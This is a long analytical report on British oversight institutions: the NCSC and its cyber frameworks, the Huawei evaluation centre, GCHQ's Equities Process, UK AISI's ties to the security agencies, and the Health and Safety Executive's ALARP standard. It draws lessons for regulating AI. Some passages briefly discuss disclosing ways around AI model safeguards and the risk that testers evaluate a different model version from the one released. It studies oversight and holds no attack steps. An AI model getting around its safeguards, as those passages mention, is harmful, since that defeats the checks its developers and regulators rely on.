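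The Cyber Assessment Framework, published in 2018, is for organisations whose failure would harm the public, such as water companies. It sets out 14 principles under four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attack, detecting incidents and limiting their effects. Each principle has specific outcomes, and an assessor uses lists of typical good and bad signs to mark each outcome as achieved, partly achieved or not achieved. The NCSC wrote the framework to support new regulations on the security of essential services, which each industry's existing regulator enforces. Regulators for energy, drinking water and aviation adopted or adapted the framework, so the Drinking Water Inspectorate now assesses water companies using questions that the NCSC drafted.

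### What the annual reviews report

In the year to August 2025 the NCSC received 1,727 reports and gave support in 429 incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*. It classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, and 18 as highly significant, up from 12. The total was almost unchanged from 430 the previous year. Attacks may have become much more serious while staying equally common, or the NCSC may have concentrated its effort on the worst. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the second would make the 130 percent rise in nationally significant incidents less alarming. Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, doubted that British strategy was moving fast enough to keep up.

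Attacks on infrastructure have had a higher profile since then. In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure, about 75 percent of them linked to hostile states. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* gives the period as the 12 months to May, but Computer Weekly's headline is *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). The longer period is more plausible, because at 200 every five months, a year's attacks on infrastructure alone would outnumber all the incidents the NCSC handled in 2024–25.

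The latest review covers the year to 31 August 2026, the centre's tenth (NCSC, *Understanding the threat*, 2026). Its main subject is AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported Horne's argument that AI had produced no new kind of attack but had made it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. The NCSC thought it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. It conceded that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws.

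The review also describes the government's own use of AI. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot in which frontier AI systems searched government networks for weaknesses. The government then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. A further £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and the threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

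All this makes the NCSC more of an operator than an adviser, perhaps because advice has had limited effect. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who had written a year earlier that people know how to build secure products but the commercial incentives to do so "are not sufficient". In July 2026 ministers launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge that asks firms to make security a board responsibility and sign up for the NCSC's early warning service. The pledge has 60 signatories and no enforcement mechanism, according to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). The Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover, which all suffered attacks in 2025, did not sign.

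### Huawei and the evaluation centre it paid for

In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, chose the Chinese company Huawei as a supplier for its new national network. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that officials had known of the plan since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006. By then Huawei's equipment was going into the network, and the government looked for a way to keep it there safely.

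In response, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the source code of Huawei's products. In 2013 the committee objected that this left Huawei policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to supply the staff.

The government kept Huawei as the employer but added supervision. From 2014 a senior GCHQ official chaired an oversight board with members from government departments, British telephone companies and Huawei. GCHQ took a leading part in appointing the centre's senior staff. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published an annual report.

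#### What the engineers found

The early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, and its 2019 report was severe. One problem was that the centre could not be sure it was studying the right software. Telephone masts run a machine-readable version of the source code called a binary, which Huawei's computers produced. To check that an installed binary matches the source code, an engineer builds another from that code and compares the two. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the results differed, even when nothing suspicious had happened. Finding no problems in the source code therefore proved little about the software running in British masts.

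Huawei's engineering was also poor. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library whose maintainers regularly fix security flaws, so a careful company keeps one up-to-date copy in a product. In the software for one type of mobile base station, the centre's engineers found 70 full copies of four versions, some of them old and known to be vulnerable. They also found hundreds of uses of data-copying functions that can let an attacker overwrite a machine's memory, although Huawei's own coding rules were supposed to prevent this.

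These defects came from Huawei's careless programming, and any competent attacker could have exploited them. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The board pointed out that Huawei had made similar promises before, and reported in 2020 that it had seen no overall improvement during 2019.

Huawei paid the people who found all this. Boeing also paid its designees, some of whom spotted serious problems, but their findings stayed inside Boeing. The Banbury findings became public because the centre reported to a board that was chaired by GCHQ, included Huawei's customers and published its reports. Huawei tolerated this because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. An AI developer might accept a similar arrangement if a large market required one, but no government has yet made access to its market conditional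 on anything as intrusive.

AI testers also face a form of the binary problem. A developer may give them one version of a model and release another with different training or safeguards. If testers cannot check that the two match, their results apply only to the version they tested.

#### The decision to remove Huawei

Despite these reports, the NCSC advised that Britain could manage the risk by limiting where operators used Huawei equipment. In January 2020 the government classed the company as a "high risk vendor". It barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks, where the most sensitive functions are, and from sensitive sites such as nuclear plants. It capped Huawei's share of the rest, mostly masts and their radio equipment, at 35 percent.

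The cap lasted less than six months. In May the United States stopped Huawei from using American technology to make its chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the evaluation centre could no longer expect to assess them adequately. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

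The NCSC's reasoning was sound, since an assessment of old chips reveals little about new ones. But the American government had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei for more than a year, and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the cap in March. Ministers might well have found another reason to exclude the company if the NCSC had not supplied one. Ten years of testing had produced detailed evidence of bad engineering without getting Huawei removed, but a foreign government's trade sanction led to the decision to remove it within two months.

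### An adviser paired with an enforcer

In January 2020 the government had only limited legal power over which equipment private telephone companies bought, so it relied on operators' cooperation while it prepared a law. That law, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, requires operators to protect their networks. Ministers make detailed regulations and publish a code of practice, both based largely on the NCSC's technical work. The communications regulator, Ofcom, monitors the operators and can fine them up to 10 percent of turnover. An operator that departs from the code must explain why if Ofcom asks. Ministers can also issue legal directions restricting particular suppliers, and in October 2022 they used this power to give 35 companies binding deadlines for removing Huawei equipment.

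The NCSC has no power to punish under the Act, and this helps it do its job, because a company that has just discovered an intruder may hesitate to seek help from someone who could fine it. The NCSC promises not to share what victims tell it in confidence without their consent. It repeated this promise in a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. The Commissioner in turn agreed to consider lower penalties for organisations that had sought the NCSC's help. Few companies would believe the same promise of confidentiality from a regulator that could also punish them.

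Pairing the NCSC with a regulator also has weaknesses. Ofcom's staff must know enough to question both the operators and the NCSC, or they will apply the code mechanically. When a network fails, it may be unclear whether the advice or the enforcement was at fault. About a dozen regulators share the work in essential services, and some have far more cyber expertise than others. The arrangement also depends on Parliament having passed a law for the regulator to enforce. UK AISI has the advisory role but no regulator paired with it.

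The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 to update the rules on essential services, would extend the pairing. The rules would also cover data centres and firms that run other organisations' computers. Organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a full account within 72. The reports would go to the NCSC as well as the regulator, so organisations would be legally required to tell the NCSC some of what they now tell it in confidence. Companies will probably still call the NCSC because they need its help, but they may be more guarded about what they write down.

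The Bill was still changing in the autumn of 2026. In August the government was considering additions that included a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers, which would extend the approach to Huawei well beyond telephone networks (Woollacott (2026), *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation. If they include a power to compel evidence from AI developers, Britain could get part of the incident investigator that the AI field lacks.

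### Keeping flaws or fixing them

GCHQ's two jobs conflict when its staff find a flaw in widely used software. If they tell the manufacturer, it can fix the flaw and protect everyone who uses the product. If they keep quiet, GCHQ can use the flaw to break into the computers of terrorists or hostile states. But those targets often use the same phones and operating systems as British hospitals, so keeping the flaw secret leaves the hospitals exposed too.

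In November 2018 GCHQ published an outline of its Equities Process, which it uses to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The starting position is that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, assesses each flaw, and a board of senior officials takes the harder cases. They consider how easily the manufacturer could fix the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield, whether other methods would yield the same intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find it and do harm. They review any decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. The NCSC's chief executive chairs a committee that oversees the process, and an independent judicial commissioner can inspect it.

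GCHQ has disclosed many flaws, and companies including Apple and Mozilla have credited CESG or the NCSC with finding bugs in their products. But GCHQ does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret, so critics have to trust that it follows its presumption in favour of disclosure. They also object that most members of the panel that decides work for agencies that want the intelligence, and that the NCSC's chief executive, who speaks for the public's security, reports to the director of GCHQ. An outside member with a vote, from the health service for example, would make the process more credible with little loss of secrecy.

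WannaCry is the critics' best example. The malware spread using EternalBlue, a tool that the American NSA had built around a flaw in Windows and reportedly used for over five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, unknown hackers published the tool in April, and WannaCry struck in May. Defenders of the system correctly point out that the victims had two months to install the patch, but with five years' notice, most of the vulnerable machines would probably have been updated or replaced.

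#### How often other people find the same flaw

The argument depends a good deal on how often someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. If this is rare, secrecy does the public little harm as long as nobody steals the tool. Two studies from 2017 reached different estimates. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 secret flaws from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found 5.7 percent of them within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used a much larger set of publicly reported flaws and estimated 15 to 20 percent.

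The RAND collection resembles an agency's stockpile more closely, but it came from a group that probably specialised in obscure flaws. The publicly reported flaws were in popular products that many people search, which pushes the rate up. The true figure for GCHQ's stockpile could be anywhere in this range, and both studies were done before AI could find flaws in bulk. According to Martin, the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind most web servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of 2026. When many people run similar models over the same code, they should find the same flaws more often. This strengthens the case for disclosure and makes a secret flaw less valuable to GCHQ, because it will not stay secret for long.

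#### Advice that changes to suit the parent agency

The conflict extends to encryption. Just after GCHQ published the Equities Process, Levy and a GCHQ codebreaker, Crispin Robinson, suggested that messaging companies could silently add an investigator to an encrypted conversation. The following May, 47 civil liberties groups, companies and security experts signed an open letter arguing that this would destroy users' trust in the software. Levy had presented the idea as a contribution to a debate, but readers could not easily tell whether he was writing as the NCSC's technical director or for GCHQ.

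A smaller episode in 2025 is more damaging. The NCSC had advised lawyers at risk of surveillance to turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts stored files so that even Apple cannot read them. In February newspapers reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to the encrypted files, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. In March the security researcher Alec Muffett noticed that the advice had disappeared from the NCSC's website. One innocent explanation is that British users could no longer turn the feature on, but the NCSC did not tell the lawyers what had changed or what to use instead.

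### A warning without the evidence

Two events in one week of 2026 tested how far people would trust the NCSC's judgement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's cryptography, so governments want organisations to move to post-quantum standards, such as those NIST published in 2024. In one of the events, on 30 November, Anthropic published research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards themselves. The NCSC judged that the research did not threaten the standards and told organisations to keep to their existing timelines, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Anyone with the mathematical skill could check this judgement, because Anthropic had published the work.

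The second event began on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use today. Whitehouse told journalists the next day that there had been a new and valid discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He saw no immediate threat and expected that only states could exploit the weakness. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

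Being part of GCHQ clearly helped the NCSC confirm within a day something that an ordinary civilian agency might not have been cleared to hear. Keeping the details secret is also defensible while the algorithms remain in use. But the agencies asking for the public's trust also break codes and benefit while other countries keep using the weak algorithms. Because the NSA influenced a NIST random-number standard, some cryptographers will want to see the mathematics eventually.

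The NCSC did not change its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the dates were a suggestion, and added, "These aren't optional." In its guidance, the NCSC calls for "urgent action". The dates are still legally optional for most organisations because the NCSC cannot set a binding deadline, but a regulator could enforce them by adopting them, as regulators did with the assessment framework. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, mostly because browser makers and large websites switched it on without users having to do anything.

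### UK AISI's ties to the security agencies

UK AISI began in 2023 outside the intelligence agencies and considered a wider range of harms than they did. Ministers narrowed its focus in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute at the time of the Munich Security Conference. They told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence laboratories and the NCSC.

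Critics feared that a narrower remit would mean weaker scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks in the name of security could declare AI systems safe too early. It was especially concerned about military use, and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. UK AISI's published work since then has been fairly thorough, as the long lists of weaknesses it has found for American developers suggest. But UK AISI now leaves several kinds of harm to others, and nobody else in government has comparable access to the models.

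In autumn 2025 the institute appointed Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* expected the appointment to cement the focus on national security and strengthen links with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted it as a step away from safety. One appointment is weak evidence for that. Beaumont had also run an AI research laboratory, the institute needed someone who could do the job immediately, and it continued to publish after he was appointed.

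In 2025, staff of the NCSC and UK AISI wrote a joint article on whether the methods used to get software flaws reported, such as paying outsiders who find them, would also work for ways around an AI model's safeguards. Someone who gets around a safeguard, like someone who finds a software flaw, can tell the developer or keep the discovery secret. UK AISI has generally told developers about the ways it has found around their safeguards.

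The choice will get harder as models improve. When an institute tests an unreleased model's hacking ability, the model may find unknown flaws in real software. The software's makers would want to know at once, but GCHQ might prefer to keep the flaws secret. The Equities Process covers flaws that the intelligence agencies find, and a public rule for flaws found in AI testing would protect the institute from suspicion. American developers, whose government asked them in September 2026 to hold models back from British testers, have a particular reason to ask where such findings go.

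UK AISI's position in government is less secure than the NCSC's. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ the duty to advise on protecting information, so the NCSC has a legal basis even though no Act names it. UK AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. He merged most of it with the business department and gave digital policy to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported.

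The following month Beaumont returned to GCHQ. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), his permanent successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up the institute in 2023.

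## The UK Health and Safety Executive: inspectors with their own laboratory

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work in Great Britain. The NCSC leaves enforcement to other bodies, partly so that companies will confide in it, but HSE's inspectors both advise firms and punish them. If a firm and an inspector disagree about what caused an explosion, HSE can recreate it with a replica at its laboratory in Derbyshire.

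### The Robens report

Parliament began to regulate factories in the early nineteenth century and added laws one industry at a time. By 1970 separate inspectorates covered factories, mines, farms, explosives, nuclear sites and chemical works. The historian Mike Esbester writes that rules for particular processes went out of date as technology changed, and that no safety law covered the work of about five million people. In a 1973 Lords debate (Hansard, *Safety and Health at Work*), a speaker pointed out that there were only 638 factory inspectors.

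In May 1970 the Employment Secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee to review the system, according to The National Archives' *Committee on Safety and Health at Work (Robens Committee)*. Its chairman, Lord Robens, ran the state-owned National Coal Board. He was an awkward choice because in 1966 one of the Board's waste tips had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children, and a tribunal had blamed the Board.

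The committee reported in July 1972, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. It concluded that Britain had too much safety law, and that the volume encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' business. It wanted the people who create a risk to control it, in consultation with the workers exposed to it, and a single authority to hold them to account. The committee believed that employers and workers had more common interest in safety than in most other matters. Defenders of the FAA's designees made a similar argument, and it has a similar weakness, because an employer can save time by leaving a guard off a saw while the worker bears the risk of injury.

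Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974, two months after an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and killed 28 people. HSE began work in January 1975.

The Act created two bodies. The Health and Safety Commission, whose members included nominees of employers, unions and local councils, set policy, and the Executive employed the inspectors. According to *Unravelling the maze* (Myers 2022), a study by former HSE staff, this separation kept the interests represented on the Commission out of the inspectors' decisions. The law barred the Commission from intervening in individual cases. The two bodies merged in the late 2000s, and ministers are now barred from intervening in individual cases too. Ministers have never formally used their power to give HSE general directions, but they control its budget, which is usually enough to make HSE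 take their views seriously.

The separate inspectorates moved into HSE over 16 years, and three later left.

| Inspectorate | Joined HSE | Left HSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories | 1975 | |
| Mines and quarries | 1975 | |
| Explosives | 1975 | |
| Chemical works (the Alkali Inspectorate) | 1975 | 1987, for a new pollution inspectorate |
| Nuclear installations | 1975 | 2014 |
| Agriculture | 1977 | |
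| Railways | 1990 | 2006, for the rail regulator |
| Offshore oil and gas | 1991 | |

The agriculture ministry objected to giving up its inspectors, which explains the two-year delay. Robens had wanted one unified inspectorate, but HSE decided against it because a nuclear inspector and a farm inspector do very different jobs. The factory, farm and quarry inspectors did eventually merge. The others kept their specialisms but shared a parent body, a legal framework and a laboratory.

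### Law that sets goals

Under the Act's central duty, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Similar duties protect members of the public whom the work might harm, and apply to companies that make machinery or chemicals for use at work. The law specifies the result, and the person or company responsible, known as the duty holder, chooses how to achieve it.

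A prescriptive rule might require a scaffold to have a guard rail of a certain height, while a goal-setting rule requires the employer to protect people from falling, whether with a rail, a net, a harness or a way of doing the job from the ground. Under a goal-setting rule, the employer can adopt a better method without waiting for Parliament to change the rule. British law still contains some prescriptive rules, including one that sets the height of guard rails in construction work. Myers notes that European directives added many of these rules from the mid-1980s, because other countries preferred more detail than Robens had envisaged.

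The Act also puts the burden of proof on the duty holder. Once a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in criminal law, but it makes sense when a firm knows its own plant far better than any inspector does. The FAA had to discover what Boeing had not told it about MCAS. Under a rule like the British one, a prosecuted firm that cannot explain why its system is safe enough risks conviction.

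HSE can approve codes of practice that explain how to meet vague legal duties. Firms do not have to follow these codes, but a firm that ignores one and is taken to court must show that it complied with the law in some other way. Robens wanted codes to replace regulations wherever possible. In practice they mostly accompanied regulations, and HSE came to rely more on ordinary guidance, which it can write and change faster.

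Small firms often want to know exactly what to do. The Act requires employers to write a safety policy, and businesses soon asked HSE for a template. HSE at first refused because it thought firms would benefit from working out the policy themselves, and it feared they would copy a template and file it away. It later gave in and provided one. HSE probably understood the law correctly, but small firms probably had a point too, because goal-setting regulation suits a company with its own safety engineers much better than one without them.

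Operators of the most dangerous sites must identify themselves to HSE and submit a written safety report for it to assess. A committee formed after Flixborough proposed this, and regulations from the 1980s onwards made it a requirement. The offshore oil industry later got its own version, the safety case.

HSE applies the same reasoning to AI in the workplace. Its January 2026 board minutes record the view that employers must already identify and manage the risks of any AI they use, so inspectors can deal with it under existing law (HSE, 2026). The duty to protect the public is so broad that it could arguably cover a British company that builds a dangerous model. But the breadth of this duty has caused HSE trouble before. Myers lists deaths in custody, medical judgement and people falling off cliffs among the cases that made it hard to decide where the duty ends. As early as 1975, the Employment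 Secretary, Michael Foot, wrote to HSE to set limits on what it should pursue.

### What an inspector can do

An inspector can enter a workplace without an appointment, take samples and photographs, and require people to answer questions. Most visits end with advice. If the inspector finds a breach of the law, they can issue an improvement notice, which identifies the breach and sets a deadline for fixing it. A joinery workshop with no system for extracting wood dust might get one. If an activity risks serious injury, such as work in a deep trench with unsupported sides, the inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop it, immediately if necessary.

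Before 1974, inspectors had to ask a court for an order to stop dangerous work, which took so long that they got only a handful each year. Inspectors now issue thousands of notices, and firms appeal against very few of them. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force until a tribunal decides. The power to issue notices is probably HSE's most useful, because it is quick and inspectors can use it on the spot.

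Ignoring a notice or seriously failing to meet the Act's duties is a crime. HSE brings its own prosecutions in England and Wales. The law firm Gordons reports in *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) that HSE had brought 250 prosecutions in the previous year, with a conviction rate of 88 percent and fines of £34.5 million. That is roughly £157,000 per conviction. The Crown Court can impose unlimited fines, and Merlin Entertainments paid £5 million after two roller coaster trains collided at Alton Towers in 2015. Directors can face charges personally if they agreed to an offence or caused it by neglect. HSE cannot prosecute government departments, but it can censure them.

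HSE reaches only a small fraction of workplaces this way. BTO's *Health and Safety Executive's focus for 2026* reports that its target for 2025–26 was 14,000 inspections that did not follow an accident or complaint, and Britain has well over a million employers. Local councils inspect most shops and offices, and most firms rarely or never see an HSE inspector. Notices and prosecutions work mainly by making other firms take the advice seriously. HSE also gets help from safety representatives, whom unions have had the legal right to appoint since the 1970s and who know where people take shortcuts. The number of workplaces with a representative has fallen along with union membership.

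### How safe is safe enough

"Reasonably practicable" got its accepted meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued after part of an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed her husband. The Court of Appeal held that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and could leave the risk in place only if these were in "gross disproportion" to it. Risk specialists call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

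Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a firm would act only if the benefits exceeded the costs, whereas ALARP requires it to act unless the costs are far greater than the benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

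In most cases an inspector compares what the firm does with recognised good practice, without calculating anything. HSE settles what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, unions and other specialists. A firm that wants to do something else must show that its method works at least as well. HSE also warns its staff against demanding too much. A measure is not reasonably practicable merely because a few excellent firms have adopted it, and an old factory may not have to meet the standards of a new one. Calculation is used when the technology is new or an accident could be very serious, but even then HSE does not let it override good practice.

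#### Limits on tolerable risk

Costs matter only within certain limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of dying in a year. For workers, HSE normally regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who benefit less from the activity and did not choose it. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group, and HSE will not usually ask for further reductions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the duty holder has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

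The upper limit for workers rarely makes a difference. Britain's deadliest main sector, farming, forestry and fishing, had 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2025/26 (HSE, 2026). That is about 1 in 12,000, or a twelfth of the limit. Some jobs are much more dangerous than their sector's average, but nearly all the work of reducing risk happens in the middle band.

#### A worked example

Suppose a factory employs 50 people on a process that gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A new enclosure would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 and last 20 years.

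Without the enclosure, the expected number of deaths over 20 years is 50 × 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.1. With it, the number is 50 × 20 × 1/100,000 = 0.01. The enclosure therefore prevents 0.09 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is 0.09 × £2 million = £180,000.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the firm would buy the enclosure only if it cost less than £180,000. To apply ALARP, the firm also needs a disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, states that a measure is not worth doing if costs divided by benefits exceed this factor. With a factor of 3, the firm would have to buy the enclosure at any price up to £540,000.

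HSE has no formula for the factor. It cites rules of thumb from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for workers, and from 2 to 10 for the public, depending on how high the risk is. The courts have given no authoritative guidance.

The answer also depends on the other numbers. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the cost of one fatal injury at £2,264,000, which would raise the ceiling to about £611,000. HSE also discounts future benefits at an effective 1.5 percent a year, and applying that to the original £2 million lowers the ceiling to around £465,000. Whether a £500,000 enclosure is compulsory therefore depends on which reasonable assumptions a firm uses. The starting risk matters most. If the true figure were 1 in 5,000, the ceiling would be £1.14 million, and for a rare accident nobody can easily distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 10,000.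 HSE expects firms to test how much their conclusions depend on such guesses, especially if they want to prove that they need not spend more.

An economist might object that the £540,000 would save more lives elsewhere, such as in a hospital. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, objects that the gross disproportion test comes from a claim for damages that predates the 1974 Act, whereas HSE uses it in criminal law. Both points are fair, but the firm that estimates the benefit also pays for the enclosure, so its estimates will tend to be low, and a factor of 3 roughly corrects for that. The workers also take the risk, while the firm keeps whatever it saves. The European Commission argued that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave employers too much room, but it lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

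The calculation is hardly possible for advanced AI, because nobody knows the equivalent of the 1 in 10,000. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared such limits across industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and concluded that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommended that companies set limits on risk, use them to help choose which model abilities should trigger extra precautions, and base their decisions mainly on those abilities. HSE's practice offers some reassurance, since its inspectors mostly rely on agreed good practice and seldom need the calculation. But they can do that because industries have had decades to reach agreement.

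### The laboratory at Buxton

HSE's laboratory is older than HSE. HSE's *Our History Timeline* traces it to 1911, when the Home Office set up a station on the Cumberland coast to study explosions in coal mines. The work moved in 1927 to Harpur Hill, above the town of Buxton. The government wanted a site away from working mines, so that the explosions would not alarm miners' families, and the people of Buxton were used to blasting from the local quarries. In 1964 the laboratory built a 1,200-foot concrete tunnel for setting off explosions and measuring how they travelled.

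Its scientists also invented instruments. Miners used to test for methane by watching the flame of a safety lamp. In 1962 Alan Baker, who worked at the laboratory's parent organisation, patented the pellistor, an electronic sensor that led to portable gas detectors. When HSE took over the mines laboratories in 1975, it combined them with a laboratory that studied workplace air and another that approved electrical equipment for use near flammable gases.

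After a serious accident, the laboratory finds out what physically happened. On 18 November 1987 a fire started under a wooden escalator at King's Cross underground station in London. It seemed manageable for a quarter of an hour, but then flames burst into the ticket hall, and 31 people died. A computer model suggested that the flames had lain flat along the escalator's sloping trench instead of rising towards the ceiling, which would have sent a jet of flame into the hall. Experts thought this unlikely. HSE's scientists built a one-third-scale replica of the escalator at Buxton and set fire to it. The flames lay down in the trench and then erupted at the top, as the computer model had predicted and survivors had described. This behaviour, now called the trench effect, was unknown before the fire.

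With only a disputed computer model, the inquiry might have been left with two groups of experts contradicting each other. HSE settled the matter by burning an escalator in an experiment, which it could do because it already had the site and the staff. Governments seldom build such facilities during an inquiry.

Inspectors and courts use the laboratory's findings. When a chain or crane fails, the laboratory's engineers can examine the broken parts and tell whether the cause was a bad weld, an overload or years of neglect, which can determine who faces prosecution. After a rail broke under a train at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people, HSE's investigation established that metal fatigue had cracked it. In 2005 a court fined the maintenance contractor £10 million, later reduced on appeal, and the track's owner £3.5 million. The laboratory also supplies evidence for HSE's guidance, for example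 by measuring how much dust or vapour workers breathe in. In 1998 its scientists developed a device that detects certain chemicals in a person's breath, so that employers can check whether their precautions work.

In 1995 HSE tried to make the laboratory more commercial by turning it into an agency that dealt with the rest of HSE as a contractor deals with a customer. The laboratory remained part of HSE, which renamed it the HSE Science and Research Centre in 2018. Health & Wellbeing at Work's *The Health and Safety Executive Science and Research Centre* puts its staff at 380. The commercial work continued, and Myers records that ministers came to see the laboratory as a possible source of revenue.

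Selling tests and training to industry pays for equipment and keeps scientists in touch with what firms are doing, but it also means HSE earns money from companies it may later have to prosecute. There is little sign that this has corrupted the science. However, a laboratory that depends on paying customers will drift towards the questions those customers ask, and away from subjects such as escalator fires, which nobody would have paid it to research in advance.

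### How much of the fall in deaths was HSE's doing

Work in Britain has become far less deadly since 1974, when more than 650 employees were killed. The number of workers killed was 495 in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26. The latest rate is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers.

HSE often credits the Act with the fall in deaths and injuries. HVP Magazine's *Fatality figures at record low after 40 years* (2014) reports that HSE presented the drop in injuries as evidence of the Act's impact. Its chief executive, Sarah Albon, told the House of Commons committee that oversees HSE that the Act "has driven" the fall in deaths.

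Alan Spence, a former chief statistician of HSE, tested this claim in *What difference did Robens make?* (2022). He found that Britain's rate of fatal injury fell by 88 percent between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8 percent a year. Over roughly the same decades, the rate fell by 4.4 percent a year in France, 4.2 in Japan and 4.5 in Spain, none of which had the British system. Britain's rate had also already been falling by about 3.5 percent a year in the 1960s.

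Injuries also fell because people moved to safer jobs. In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, about as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. A study that HSE commissioned from Warwick University found that non-fatal injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and that the move to safer occupations would by itself have cut them by about 20 percent. On those figures, the move accounts for some 60 percent of the improvement.

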